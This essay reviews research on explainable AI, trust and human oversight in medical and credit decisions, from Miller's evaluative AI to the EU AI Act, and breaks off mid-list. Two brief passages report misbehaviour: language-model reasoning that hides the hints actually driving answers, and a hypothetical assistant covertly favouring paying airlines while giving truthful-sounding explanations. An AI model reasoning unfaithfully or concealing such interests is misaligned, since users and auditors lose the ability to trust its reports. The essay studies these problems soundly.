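Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence rarely gives an opinion, but asks what you are planning and tells you what counts for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you suggest, until you decide. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, and only three chose Bluster. Yet most decision-support tools work like Bluster. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this design "recommend and defend".

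Miller calls the alternative *evaluative AI*. It is modelled on the way experts seem to reach a diagnosis: they think of several possible causes, look for evidence for and against each, and settle on the one that fits best. A session with such a system has these steps:

1. The system may hide options that are very unlikely, but it doesn't pick one.
2. The user chooses a hypothesis to examine.
3. The system displays the evidence for that hypothesis and the evidence against it.
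4. The user examines other hypotheses, or compares two of them, for as long as they find it useful.
5. The user decides.

Evaluative AI differs from the contrastive explanations that Miller's earlier work recommended. A program that explains why it chose A rather than B usually gives only the evidence for A and against B. Evaluative AI gives the evidence for and against every option, including those the system rates as unlikely.

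### One diagnosis in two designs

Miller's example is a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. In the usual design, a program might display "basal cell carcinoma", a type of skin cancer, and support this with the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding. The doctor then has to accept or reject the diagnosis.

In the evaluative design, the program highlights three of the seven conditions: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma and sees the same four findings in its favour, but also three against it: the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour. Asymmetry and colour change are well-known warning signs of melanoma, so the doctor would probably look at melanoma next.

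| | Usual design | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | The program considers seven and shows one | The program hides four and shows three |
| Findings | The program shows those that support its answer | The program shows those on both sides |
| Whether a finding counts for or against a diagnosis | The program decides | The program decides |
| Weighing the findings | The program does it, and the doctor may check | The doctor does it |
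| Diagnosis | The program proposes one, and the doctor accepts or rejects it | The doctor makes it |

With the evaluative design, the doctor still has to trust the program's shortlist and evidence, but draws the conclusion themselves instead of trusting the program's, as they would with the usual design.

This changes the conflict that Narayanan and Tan describe, in which one person has to both trust a tool and question it. Miller observes that users of decision support judge both the world and the tool. Ordinary explanations mainly help them judge the tool, while evaluative AI is meant to help them judge the world. A doctor who asks "Could this be melanoma?" is questioning their own hypothesis, and may never wonder whether the program measured the lesion correctly. They can still trust the evidence, in C. Thi Nguyen's sense, while deliberating about the patient, just as they trust a thermometer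 while working out what is causing a fever.

The design might also make doctors more likely to read the evidence. In the pneumonia case, a doctor who selected "home" would see asthma listed as a reason *for* sending the patient home. The usual explanation contains the same mistake, but a doctor can ignore the explanation and follow the recommendation. Evaluative AI gives no recommendation to follow. Miller admits, however, that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too.

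### When checking is cheaper than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) keeps the AI's recommendation but sets a stricter standard for explanations. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify whether the answer is correct.

In their main example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze, and the user has to say whether this is true. Without an explanation, the user must either believe the AI or solve the maze. If the AI highlights a path, the user can trace it and check whether it crosses a wall.

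Suppose solving a maze takes *S* seconds, checking a path takes *V* seconds, and the AI's path is wrong with probability *e*. A user who checks every path, and solves the maze only when the path fails, needs *V* + *eS* seconds on average. This is faster than solving every maze if:

*V* + *eS* < *S*, or *V* < (1 − *e*)*S*

If solving a maze takes 60 seconds, checking the AI's answer takes 10 and the AI is wrong one time in five, the user needs 22 seconds per maze on average and makes no more mistakes than they would alone. If checking takes 50 seconds, they need 62 and would be faster solving the maze alone.

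When checking is this easy, the user hardly needs to trust the AI. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let the user tell whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%.

In most tasks, explanations help users check the AI's answer less than they do in the maze. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that states this in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can verify the answer by reading that sentence. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the user can't tell from the highlight whether the classification is right, because the reviewer may end up disappointed. The user still has to read the whole review,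 which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

The pneumonia estimate is like the film review, but harder, because chance also affects what happens to the patient. No list of facts can prove that someone will be safe at home. An explanation can sometimes expose a serious flaw, such as a program diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But Fok and Weld argue that this rarely helps, because an AI can also be wrong for a plausible reason, which gives the user no warning, or right for a bad one. In the second case, a user who notices the flaw may reject a correct answer, and has to start from scratch either way.

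Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five of these, the explanations made verification possible, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, people working with the AI did better than both in only three, and in those three, recommendations with confidence scores had the same effect without explanations. The pattern is striking but less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld could already see the results when they classified the studies. It would be more convincing if people who did not know the results had judged which explanations made verification possible.

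Suppose instead that the maze has three exits and the user has to find the nearest. Showing only the path to the exit the AI recommends is little help, because the user cannot tell whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. Miller's evaluative AI does something similar when it displays the evidence for every likely diagnosis.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

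The maze example is based on experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlighted paths generally made an AI's answers quicker to check. They treat engaging with an explanation as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefits. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that explanations may work better when a task is difficult or the reward is high, because reading them is then more likely to be worth the effort.

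So people may also accept bad advice without any settled trust in the AI, because they expect to gain too little from checking. In the maze example, a user who always defers to the AI spends no time and gets one maze in five wrong. Checking takes 22 seconds per maze, or 110 seconds for each error avoided. If the AI is wrong only once in fifty mazes, checking takes about 11 seconds per maze but 560 seconds for each error avoided. A hospital that wants doctors to keep checking an accurate program therefore has to make checking very quick, or reserve it for cases where an error would do serious harm.

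If an explanation does not let people verify the AI's answer, Fok and Weld advise them to follow whoever is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. They call this *strategy-graded* reliance. Outcome-graded reliance, by contrast, is appropriate only if the AI's advice turns out to be correct. Under the strategy-graded definition, someone who is right 60% of the time is sensible to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare case where the AI is wrong. When answers are hard to verify, appropriate reliance therefore depends again on evidence of how reliable the AI is.

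### Forcing people to think first

Hospitals and developers can also try to make people examine explanations they would otherwise skip. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick, habitual decisions so that people think more carefully. Medicine already uses some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Some had no AI. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestions with an explanation, and one of these groups also saw a warning when the AI was uncertain. The other three groups each had a different forcing function. One group had to click to see the suggestion, another had to make their own choice first, and the third had to wait 30 seconds and were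 told that the AI was processing the image.

The forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary explanations, but participants still followed some bad suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, finding them more difficult and liking and trusting them less. The forcing functions mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning those who enjoy mental effort.

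The trust result fits Narayanan and Tan's argument, since people placed less trust in the designs that made them scrutinise the AI more. But the participants rated an unfamiliar system after a short task, and may have distrusted it because it annoyed them. A hospital faces much the same practical problem either way, because doctors who dislike a safeguard will look for ways around it.

Miller objects that a forcing function only delays the AI's answer. The AI still explains a single answer and gives the user no help with the alternatives.

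More recent work suggests that the type of thinking matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people use an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a draft together with a plan of its steps. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two exercises by asking its users would probably choose the less effective one.

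### Tests of support without recommendations

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the central claim of evaluative AI, that people decide better without a recommendation. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups received a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had evidence to explore but no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

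People using evaluative AI, who explored evidence without a recommendation, took 48.5 seconds per decision, about two thirds longer than the 28.9 seconds taken by those who received only a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups, so evaluative AI showed no benefit by the usual measures.

Benk and Miller argue that these measures miss a change in *how much evidence* people require before they answer yes. They calculate this threshold as:

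c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of real themes a person finds, F is the share of absent themes they wrongly report, and z is the same function as in d′. A higher c means the person requires more evidence before reporting a theme. Someone who finds 50% of the real themes and wrongly reports 10% of the absent ones has a c of 0.64. Someone who finds 90% and wrongly reports 50% has a c of −0.64. If half the puzzles contain the theme, both are right 70% of the time, but the first person's mistakes are mostly missed themes and the second's are mostly false reports.

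| Compared with no AI | Change in c |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

All three groups with recommendations required less evidence. The drop was largest in the group that also saw explanations, though its difference from the others may be due to chance. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from absent ones, but the amount of evidence they required fell just as much. Even these participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about doctors.

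A lower threshold is not necessarily worse. These participants were cautious to begin with, and a cautious person misses many real themes. Whether a lower threshold is dangerous depends on what "yes" means. A doctor who requires less evidence to decide that a patient can safely go home will send home more patients who should have stayed, but a doctor who requires less evidence to decide that a patient needs intensive care is being more careful. The experiment shows that recommendations change how much evidence people require, and that measuring their accuracy doesn't reveal the change. A hospital would want to know this, but it doesn't show that people decide better without recommendations.

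Mastrianni and colleagues studied a situation much closer to the emergency doctor's. They gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases the clinicians had no AI. In others, a display summarised the patient's information and marked abnormal values. In the rest, the display also gave a recommendation at the end. The recommendations were wrong a quarter of the time.

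Across 816 decisions, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high when clinicians had information and a recommendation as when they had no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The two kinds of support did not differ significantly, and neither took clinicians longer than working without AI.

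This result counts against evaluative AI but does not refute it, because the display did not set out evidence for and against each option as Miller proposes. The recommendations also arrived after most clinicians had already chosen, so they worked partly as a forcing function. One emergency physician found even a wrong recommendation useful "because it forces me to stop and think". When a wrong recommendation appeared in time to be considered, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 2 of 71 decisions. A recommendation that comes after the doctor's own judgement may therefore do more good than an early recommendation or none.

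Evidence without a recommendation may improve later decisions even if it does not improve the present one. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a nutrition experiment in which people learned more from explanations without recommendations than from working without AI. Those who received recommendations after deciding showed no measurable learning. Vigilance depends on the user's own knowledge, so such learning might matter a great deal over a doctor's career.

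### Explanation as communication

All these proposals leave open what kind of thing an explanation is. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Esposito (2023) treats it as a form of communication. The idea comes from Niklas Luhmann, who held that thoughts never pass from one person to another, and that each listener builds their own understanding from what the other person communicates. If a colleague explains why they ordered a scan, we learn nothing about their neurons and do not need to. They give us a new description of what they did, fitted to our question.

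Esposito applies the same standard to machines. *Transparency* is a passive property of a system whose workings people can inspect, while *explainability* is something a system does when it answers requests in a way the user can understand. An opaque system can therefore be explainable without developers first making it simpler and less accurate. An explanation succeeds if the user understands enough to "respond, object, elaborate".

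This suits a doctor who wants to ask "What about her asthma?" and get an answer. But Esposito acknowledges that successful communication does not guarantee that people will use the result well. In the experiment on drone alerts, people who could question a chatbot resisted wrong advice less often than those who saw only the verdict, even though the chatbot may have communicated very successfully.

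### Justification instead of transparency

Some philosophers go further and argue that people want *justifiability* from explanations. They want to understand why a decision is correct, whatever caused the system to reach it. Suppose the program estimates a lower risk for patients who arrived by car, because such patients often have someone at home to look after them. An accurate account of the program would tell the doctor that the car mattered, but the doctor needs to know whether anyone is at home. Systems often use such stand-ins, so a faithful explanation may list facts that are irrelevant to whether the decision is right.

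A justification can also improve the doctor's reasoning by pointing out something they overlooked in the notes, even if that detail played no part in the program's own calculation. And when a decision is wrong, any attempt to justify it must contain a false claim, a bad inference or an omission, which an expert may notice.

An explanation that users can check may still mislead them by leaving something out. If a program justifies sending an asthmatic home by citing only good vital signs, the doctor could confirm each fact and still miss the danger, because those facts are not enough to support the conclusion. This problem doesn't arise with a path through a maze, because once the user sees that it reaches the exit, there is nothing else to consider. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rated the reasons for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, so people cannot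 be relied on to notice what is missing. Evaluative AI partly addresses this problem by requiring evidence against each option as well as for it.

### Whether the reasons must be the real ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the system produced its output. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. For example, a user can check that a path through a maze leads to the exit, even if a separate program drew the path afterwards. The weights of a large linear model are perfectly faithful, but nobody could check an answer using thousands of them.

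There is good evidence that many explanations are unfaithful. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. Adebayo and colleagues found that one method of highlighting parts of an image produced similar results even after they randomised the model's parameters, so the highlights could not have reflected what the model had learned. Rudin describes an explanation method that highlighted almost the same areas of a dog photograph to explain the label "husky" as it did to explain the label "flute".

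Language models have a similar problem. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that the step-by-step reasoning these models write often fails to reflect what led to their answers. Researchers can test this by adding a detail to a question that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a hint at one of the options. If the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the stated reasoning, the reasoning is unfaithful. How often this happens depends on the model, the task and the kind of hint, so results for 2023 models may not hold for 2026 models.

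Checking whether an explanation's reasons are true does not establish whether they led to the model's output. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news claims in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for correct labels. GPT-4 may still have relied on those incorrect reasons, and some of the correct reasons it gave may have played no part in its labels.

The pneumonia program shows when faithfulness matters. Suppose a language model writes the reasons for the program's recommendations, and for one asthmatic patient it cites a normal breathing rate. The doctor can check that claim by counting the patient's breaths, whether or not breathing rate influenced the risk estimate. An auditor needs to know how the program will treat the next thousand patients. If asthma lowers the risk estimates but the written reasons never mention it, the auditor could approve a dangerous program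 even if every explanation they read was true.

The auditor could still find the problem by changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in the records and rerunning the program, or by comparing its decisions about similar patients. These methods work because they do not depend on the written reasons. An audit that relies on explanations needs them to be faithful, but a doctor can verify a claim about a patient even if the explanation is not faithful.

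### The call to move beyond explainable AI

Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the field needs to change direction. They list 13 problems with explanations that developers add to opaque models to win users' trust. They class four as "symptoms" and nine as "root causes": two paradoxes, two conceptual confusions and five false assumptions. One assumption they consider false is that explanations can calibrate trust.

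The evidence for the symptoms is fairly strong and agrees with most experiments on reliance. In one study they cite, of 457 clinicians, a biased AI with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. The study shows that the explanations failed as a safeguard, but not that they caused the drop in accuracy.

The argument that explainable AI is *paradoxical* is much weaker. It concerns a second model that explains an opaque first one. If the second model describes the first completely, the argument goes, the first was never really opaque and needed no explanation. This half depends on how Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI. They classify any explanation known to be fully faithful as *interpretable* AI instead, so by their definition explainable AI can never completely succeed. If the description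 is incomplete, the argument leads to the same endless series of models as Durán and Jongsma's, and the same reply applies: people can test an explanation without a further explanation.

Their alternative centres on verification, a word they use differently from Fok and Weld. They want qualified experts to test and certify a system's outputs so that others can use them without understanding the system. They compare this to taking paracetamol, whose mechanism scientists still don't fully understand. Much of this resembles computational reliabilism and has the same difficulty with patients unlike those in the tests. They also recommend evaluative AI, among other approaches. They would keep many of today's explanation methods as tools for developers, but would stop using explanations to reassure users about opaque models.

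### The evidence the user still has to trust

Evaluative AI does the most to keep users thinking, and it does so by giving up trust in individual recommendations. This has a drawback even if doctors have unlimited time. In the earlier example, the doctor alone was right about 70 patients in 100, and the program was right about 85. If the hospital hides the program's recommendations, the evidence it shows instead must help the doctor get more than 15 additional patients right for the change to be worthwhile. Neither of the two recent experiments suggests an improvement of that size. A more accurate program would require an even larger improvement to justify hiding its recommendations.

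Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. An emergency doctor is accountable for high-stakes decisions but often lacks that time. Recommendations may be better when an organisation has to make many decisions. Miller also expects that evaluative AI will demand more mental effort and that users may like it less.

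The doctor must also trust the evidence on the screen, and may do so without noticing. The clinicians in the trauma experiment worried about bias and overreliance with the AI's recommendations, but had fewer concerns about its summaries of patient information, which one of them expected to be "pretty objective". Another pointed out that a summary could emphasise the wrong fact. If the skin program hides the correct diagnosis because it rates it as unlikely, the doctor may weigh the other three carefully and still be wrong. Doctors may also be more reluctant to doubt a conclusion they reached themselves than one a program recommended, even when the program chose all the evidence they saw.

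## Giving trust and scrutiny to different people

Most of the proposals so far leave one doctor to decide when to trust the pneumonia program and when to question it. In *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, Narayanan and Tan suggest giving the two jobs to different parties instead. Their argument is consistent with one person questioning a tool that someone else trusts.

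An organisation could divide the jobs in several ways, each with its own weakness.

| Who scrutinises | Who can then trust | What the scrutiny covers | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | The patient | One recommendation and its local explanation | A pattern that shows only across many patients |
| An auditor | The doctor | The whole system, through global explanations and samples of past decisions | An unusual patient who arrives today |
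| The developer | The regulator | The model, its training data and its test results | Faults that would be expensive for the developer to find |
| The regulator | Hospitals and the public | The developer's evidence | Anything the developer left out |

A hospital could combine these arrangements. An auditor would have had a good chance of catching the program's mistake about asthma, because it affected asthmatic patients as a group. A doctor at the bedside is more likely to notice that one patient looks much worse than their test results.

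### The AI-user dyad

Ferrario and Loi give the most detailed account of the division between doctor and patient. They argue that explanations cannot justify a doctor in monitoring an AI system less. They then ask whether explanations could help justify the public in trusting the AI system and its user as a pair, which they call the AI-user dyad. In that case, the patient trusts the doctor and the AI system together.

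| | Trust in the AI | Trust in the AI-user dyad |
|---|---|---|
| Who trusts | The doctor | The patient, or the public |
| What they trust | The algorithm | The doctor and the algorithm working together |
| What reliability means | The algorithm's outputs are accurate | The decisions the doctor makes with the algorithm's help are accurate |
| What the person believes | The output is accurate enough for the task | The diagnosis is accurate enough by public and institutional standards |
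| What the person does | The doctor checks the outputs less | The patient checks the pair's decisions less |

The conditions for justified and warranted trust stay the same, but they now apply to the patient's belief that the pair is reliable. A patient who trusts the pair monitors it less, for example by not asking for a second opinion.

Explanations can contribute to this kind of trust because the doctor's checking no longer reduces it. A doctor who uses an explanation to check a recommendation does not fully trust the AI, but may make the pair more reliable by catching errors before they affect patients, even though the algorithm makes as many errors as before.

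Ferrario and Loi give the example of an experienced dermatologist who consults an AI that classifies images of skin lesions as cancerous or not. The two disagree about one patient. The dermatologist is tempted to ignore the AI but hesitates, because on average it is more accurate than doctors with similar experience. They then look at an explanation that highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer, and see that these are far from the lesion. The dermatologist thinks those areas are very unlikely to have anything to do with the nature of the lesion, and follows their own judgement.

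This makes the pair more reliable only if misplaced highlights are a good enough sign of error. In the earlier example of 100 cases, only the program was right in 20 and only the doctor in 5, so when they disagreed, the program was right four times as often. If the same figures hold for the dermatologist, misplaced highlights justify overriding the AI only if they are more than four times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

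Suppose that, in these disagreements, the highlights miss the lesion in 60% of the cases where the AI is wrong and 10% where it is right. A dermatologist who overrides the AI whenever this happens will correct 3 errors and reject 2 correct answers, so the pair will be right in 86 cases out of 100, compared with 85 for the AI alone. But if the highlights miss the lesion in only 30% of the cases where the AI is wrong, the dermatologist will correct 1.5 errors on average and still reject 2 correct answers, so the pair will do slightly worse than the AI alone.

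Highlights may not be a reliable sign of error, since some highlighting methods produce similar pictures even after researchers randomise the model. Highlights on the lesion would not have shown that the AI was right, either.

### Why patients may need doctors who doubt the AI

Ferrario and Loi describe an apparent paradox, that the public can trust AI only if it can trust at least some users not to trust AI fully. Both conditions can hold because the patient trusts the dyad of doctor and program, while the doctor decides how far to trust the program. If the doctor always followed the program, the dyad would be exactly as reliable as the program alone. The doctor can improve on the program only by overriding it at the right moments, which requires some doubt.

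If a program is accurate enough, patients may get more accurate decisions from a doctor who always defers to it than from one who sometimes doubts it, but they might still object. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, discuss Holland and Stocks's distinction between three attitudes patients have towards doctors. *Reliance* is the everyday expectation that a doctor will apply professional standards. *Specific trust* is the belief that the doctor will consider this patient's individual needs, and *general trust* is an unconditional sense of safety. A doctor who defers to an excellent program for every patient may deserve reliance, but it is harder to see how the doctor deserves specific trust.

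Mattioli and Pelillo argue that medical AI needs trust at three levels. Patients need to trust their doctors to interpret AI outputs responsibly. Doctors need to trust AI tools to provide reliable and transparent reasoning, and institutions need to trust that they can adopt these tools without compromising ethical and professional standards. Mattioli and Pelillo think opacity threatens this chain of trust because it deprives doctors of sufficient reason to believe in a system. Computational reliabilists would reply that good test results give doctors sufficient reason.

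If trust means not asking questions, a chain in which patients, doctors and the hospital all trust leaves nobody to notice that asthma lowers the estimated risk. Mattioli and Pelillo can avoid this problem, since a doctor who interprets outputs responsibly will presumably doubt some of them. But that doctor will not fully trust the AI, so the chain needs at least one person who keeps questioning it.

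### Whether anyone can measure a pair's reliability

Developers can test an algorithm on thousands of old records, but Ferrario and Loi point out that nobody has comparable data on a particular doctor working with a particular AI. Even if a hospital collected such data, patients would probably never see it, because a poor result would stigmatize the doctor and the hospital.

The numbers involved are large. In the favourable version of the example, the dermatologist overrides the AI for 5 patients in 100 and gains one correct decision. To distinguish this gain from chance at the usual 95% level, a researcher would need about

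*n* = 1.96² × 0.05 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,900

patients whose true diagnosis later became known. Here 0.05 is the share of patients for whom the dermatologist overrides the AI, and 0.01 is the net gain per patient. Even with 1,900 patients, the study would detect a real gain of this size only about half the time. The researcher would have to repeat it for every other dermatologist, and again after any major update to the AI.

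Ferrario and Loi conclude that explainability gives patients a "meaningful proxy" for how reliable a doctor and an AI are as a pair. Patients can't find out how often their doctor catches the AI's errors, but they may be able to find out whether the doctor receives explanations. This proxy is useful only if explanations make pairs more reliable on average. Researchers can test that by pooling results from many doctors, and Ferrario and Loi call for such research. The experiments so far are discouraging, since explanations have often led people to accept bad advice along with good. At present, a patient who hears that a hospital's AI is explainable has learned little about whether the doctor will catch its mistakes.

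According to Ferrario and Loi, the philosopher Ramón Alvarado thinks that the reliability of an AI system depends on understanding the nature, distribution and source of its errors, and he doubts that physicians can do this. Ferrario and Loi reply that explanations could be key to the reliability of the physician-AI pair to the extent that they help physicians detect errors. This is sensible, but it doesn't resolve Alvarado's doubt. The dermatologist noticed a problem because the highlights were in an obviously wrong place, and many errors will be harder to see.

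### Liability has to match the division

It is also difficult to have an auditor scrutinise the program so that the doctor can trust it. If a court can hold doctors liable for the program's errors, they have good reason to keep checking it, whatever the auditor found. A regulator could remove this reason by limiting doctors' liability, as Narayanan and Tan suggest.

If a hospital wants its doctors to stop checking the program, somebody else should accept liability for the errors the auditor missed. Doctors can reasonably remain liable if the hospital wants them to scrutinise the program so that patients can trust the result, as long as they have enough time and information to do so. A hospital that told its doctors to trust the program, gave them no time to check it and then blamed them for the program's mistakes would have the disadvantages of both arrangements.

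### Auditors and the cost of control

An auditor may come to trust the system too. After auditing the pneumonia program every year for five years and finding nothing wrong, they may skim the parts that have always been fine. If they have become disposed not to question the program, the conflict that Narayanan and Tan describe has moved from the doctor to the auditor.

The conflict is less severe for an auditor than for a doctor, because nobody needs the auditor to trust the program. A doctor who stops questioning it has more attention for patients, but questioning it is the auditor's main task. The hospital can also change its auditors regularly, or plant faults in the material they review to see whether they find them. But someone must then check that the hospital does this properly. Adding more supervisors moves the problem further from the patient, but eventually people have to trust a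 supervisor nobody checks.

Ferrario and Loi suggest that society might want new institutions to audit AI-user dyads. Patients may have good grounds for trusting a hospital, such as its reputation, even though the performance of its doctors and AI systems did not cause that trust. Auditors could help connect trust to performance. But Ferrario and Loi leave open whether such institutions are compatible with high public trust, and Onora O'Neill's warning that tighter controls can damage trust is a reason to doubt that they are. If a hospital announced a special inspectorate for AI-assisted diagnoses, some patients might start to worry about diagnoses they had never questioned.

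Part of this worry depends on the definition of trust. If trust means not monitoring someone, a public that employs auditors to monitor doctors trusts those doctors less by definition. An individual patient may still feel safer and check less because the auditors exist. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) draws on a philosophical distinction between *trust*, which rests on beliefs about someone's motives, values or commitments, and *confidence*, which rests on outside safeguards such as professional certificates and laws. A patient who knows nothing about a doctor's character can still be confident that the hospital will treat them properly. Audits might therefore reduce trust while increasing confidence, and many patients would probably accept that.

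The rest of O'Neill's worry is about how people react to control, so it needs evidence. If auditors counted how often each doctor overrode the program, some doctors might override it more often to look independent, and others might stop overriding it to avoid awkward questions. Either reaction could make the doctor and program together less reliable.

### Evidence for users without an expert

Patients usually have a doctor between them and the AI. Manzini and colleagues consider AI assistants that plan and carry out tasks for their users, often with no professional to scrutinise each output. In those cases, any division of labour has to involve the developer and outside bodies.

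Manzini and colleagues argue that users need to consider both the assistant and the company that developed it. Each should be *competent* (able to do what users expect) and *aligned* (serving users' interests and values). For example, a user may think of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit them, when its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for privileged access. The assistant could truthfully explain that a flight fits the user's budget and timetable without revealing this arrangement.

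Users therefore need other evidence, and Manzini and colleagues recommend collecting it at three levels:

- *Design.* Developers should test how people interact with an assistant as well as what it can do. They should look for features that lead people to trust it too much, and continue to monitor it after release.
- *Organisational practices.* Companies should make claims about safety and privacy that are precise enough for others to disprove. They should also set up internal review bodies and have assistants tested by teams that work independently of those building them.
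- *Outside governance.* Regulators, auditors and professional bodies should check what companies do, hold them to account and give users a way to seek redress.

Each level makes up for weaknesses in the one before. Good design isn't enough because large models can behave unexpectedly and assistants will face situations nobody tested, such as two assistants competing for the same concert tickets. Organisational practices aren't enough because companies have commercial interests and may keep some information secret for safety reasons. Outside governance has a weakness too, which Manzini and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. One company may develop the underlying model and another the assistant, so it can be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

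Manzini and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, think that good documentation can largely replace direct trust in developers. But most people will never read a technical report, and Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that such documents are often meant for regulators and experts, so ordinary users have to trust the experts. Manzini and colleagues also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case of a company betraying its customers' trust. The scandal also shows that companies can deceive outside regulators, because the cars' software recognised official tests and reduced emissions during them.

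### Explanations for contesting a decision

Patients, loan applicants and other *decision subjects*, the people whom decisions are about, may need explanations of their own, for instance to contest a decision. In *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, Nannini reports Vredenburgh's argument that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". On this view, people need explanations to represent their interests, follow the rules and hold decision-makers accountable when institutions they did not choose make decisions about them.

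A loan applicant does not need to trust the bank to ask for an explanation, and may ask because they suspect that the bank made a mistake. If the bank refused the loan unlawfully, an explanation that reassured the applicant would harm them. Researchers should therefore judge such an explanation by whether it helps people find grounds for a challenge, not by whether it makes them trust the bank.

Why someone wants an explanation also affects what it should contain. In *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, Langenbucher notes that people may want to check the data behind their credit score, find out whether they consented to its use, improve their score or prepare a lawsuit. In one example, taken from a textbook by Christoph Molnar, a model gives a woman a 24.2% chance of getting the credit score she wants. A program then searches for small changes to her data that would raise the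 chance above 50%, and lists the ten best sets of changes. Some include a shorter loan, which she could ask for. But seven of the ten require her to become "skilled", seven require her to be younger, and four require her to be a man.

The last two suggestions are useless as advice, but a lawyer might value them most because they suggest that the model uses age and gender. A company that removed impossible suggestions to make its explanations more helpful would also remove possible evidence of discrimination.

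Langenbucher adds that an explanation does not give people control over a decision. An applicant may understand why a bank refused a loan and still think the refusal unfair or unlawful. To get it changed, they need someone with the authority to review it, such as a senior employee, a regulator or a court.

### Two European rulings on credit scores

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice has interpreted this law in two cases about credit scores.

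The earlier ruling, from December 2023, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Nannini, the court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding. A bank therefore can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. In Ferrario and Loi's terms, a dyad's decision still counts as automated under the law when the human half contributes very little.

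The other ruling, of 27 February 2025, concerned someone who could not get a mobile phone contract because of a poor credit score. The agency, Dun & Bradstreet, refused to explain in detail how it had calculated the score, saying this was a trade secret. As Langenbucher describes the judgment, the company did not have to disclose a complex algorithm, but it did have to give an explanation that an average consumer could understand, for instance by saying how different personal data would have changed the score. The court also accepted that courts could review the disputed information.

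This seems a reasonable compromise between the consumer and the company, but the company still controls the explanation, because many different changes could have raised the same score and it can choose which ones to mention. Langenbucher doubts that courts know enough about the technology to tell whether such an explanation is accurate or manipulated, and suggests that independent experts may have to check it. Nannini describes a similar arrangement in academic work on the GDPR, in which individuals receive an explanation they can understand while regulators and experts get deeper access to the system. Some scholars warn that even this will achieve little if regulators lack the expertise to use that access.

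### Oversight and explanation in the AI Act

Three articles of the EU's AI Act concern explanation and scrutiny of *high-risk* AI systems. They place duties on *providers*, who develop systems or have them developed, and on *deployers*, the organisations that use them.

- *Article 13* requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limitations.
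- *Article 14* requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.
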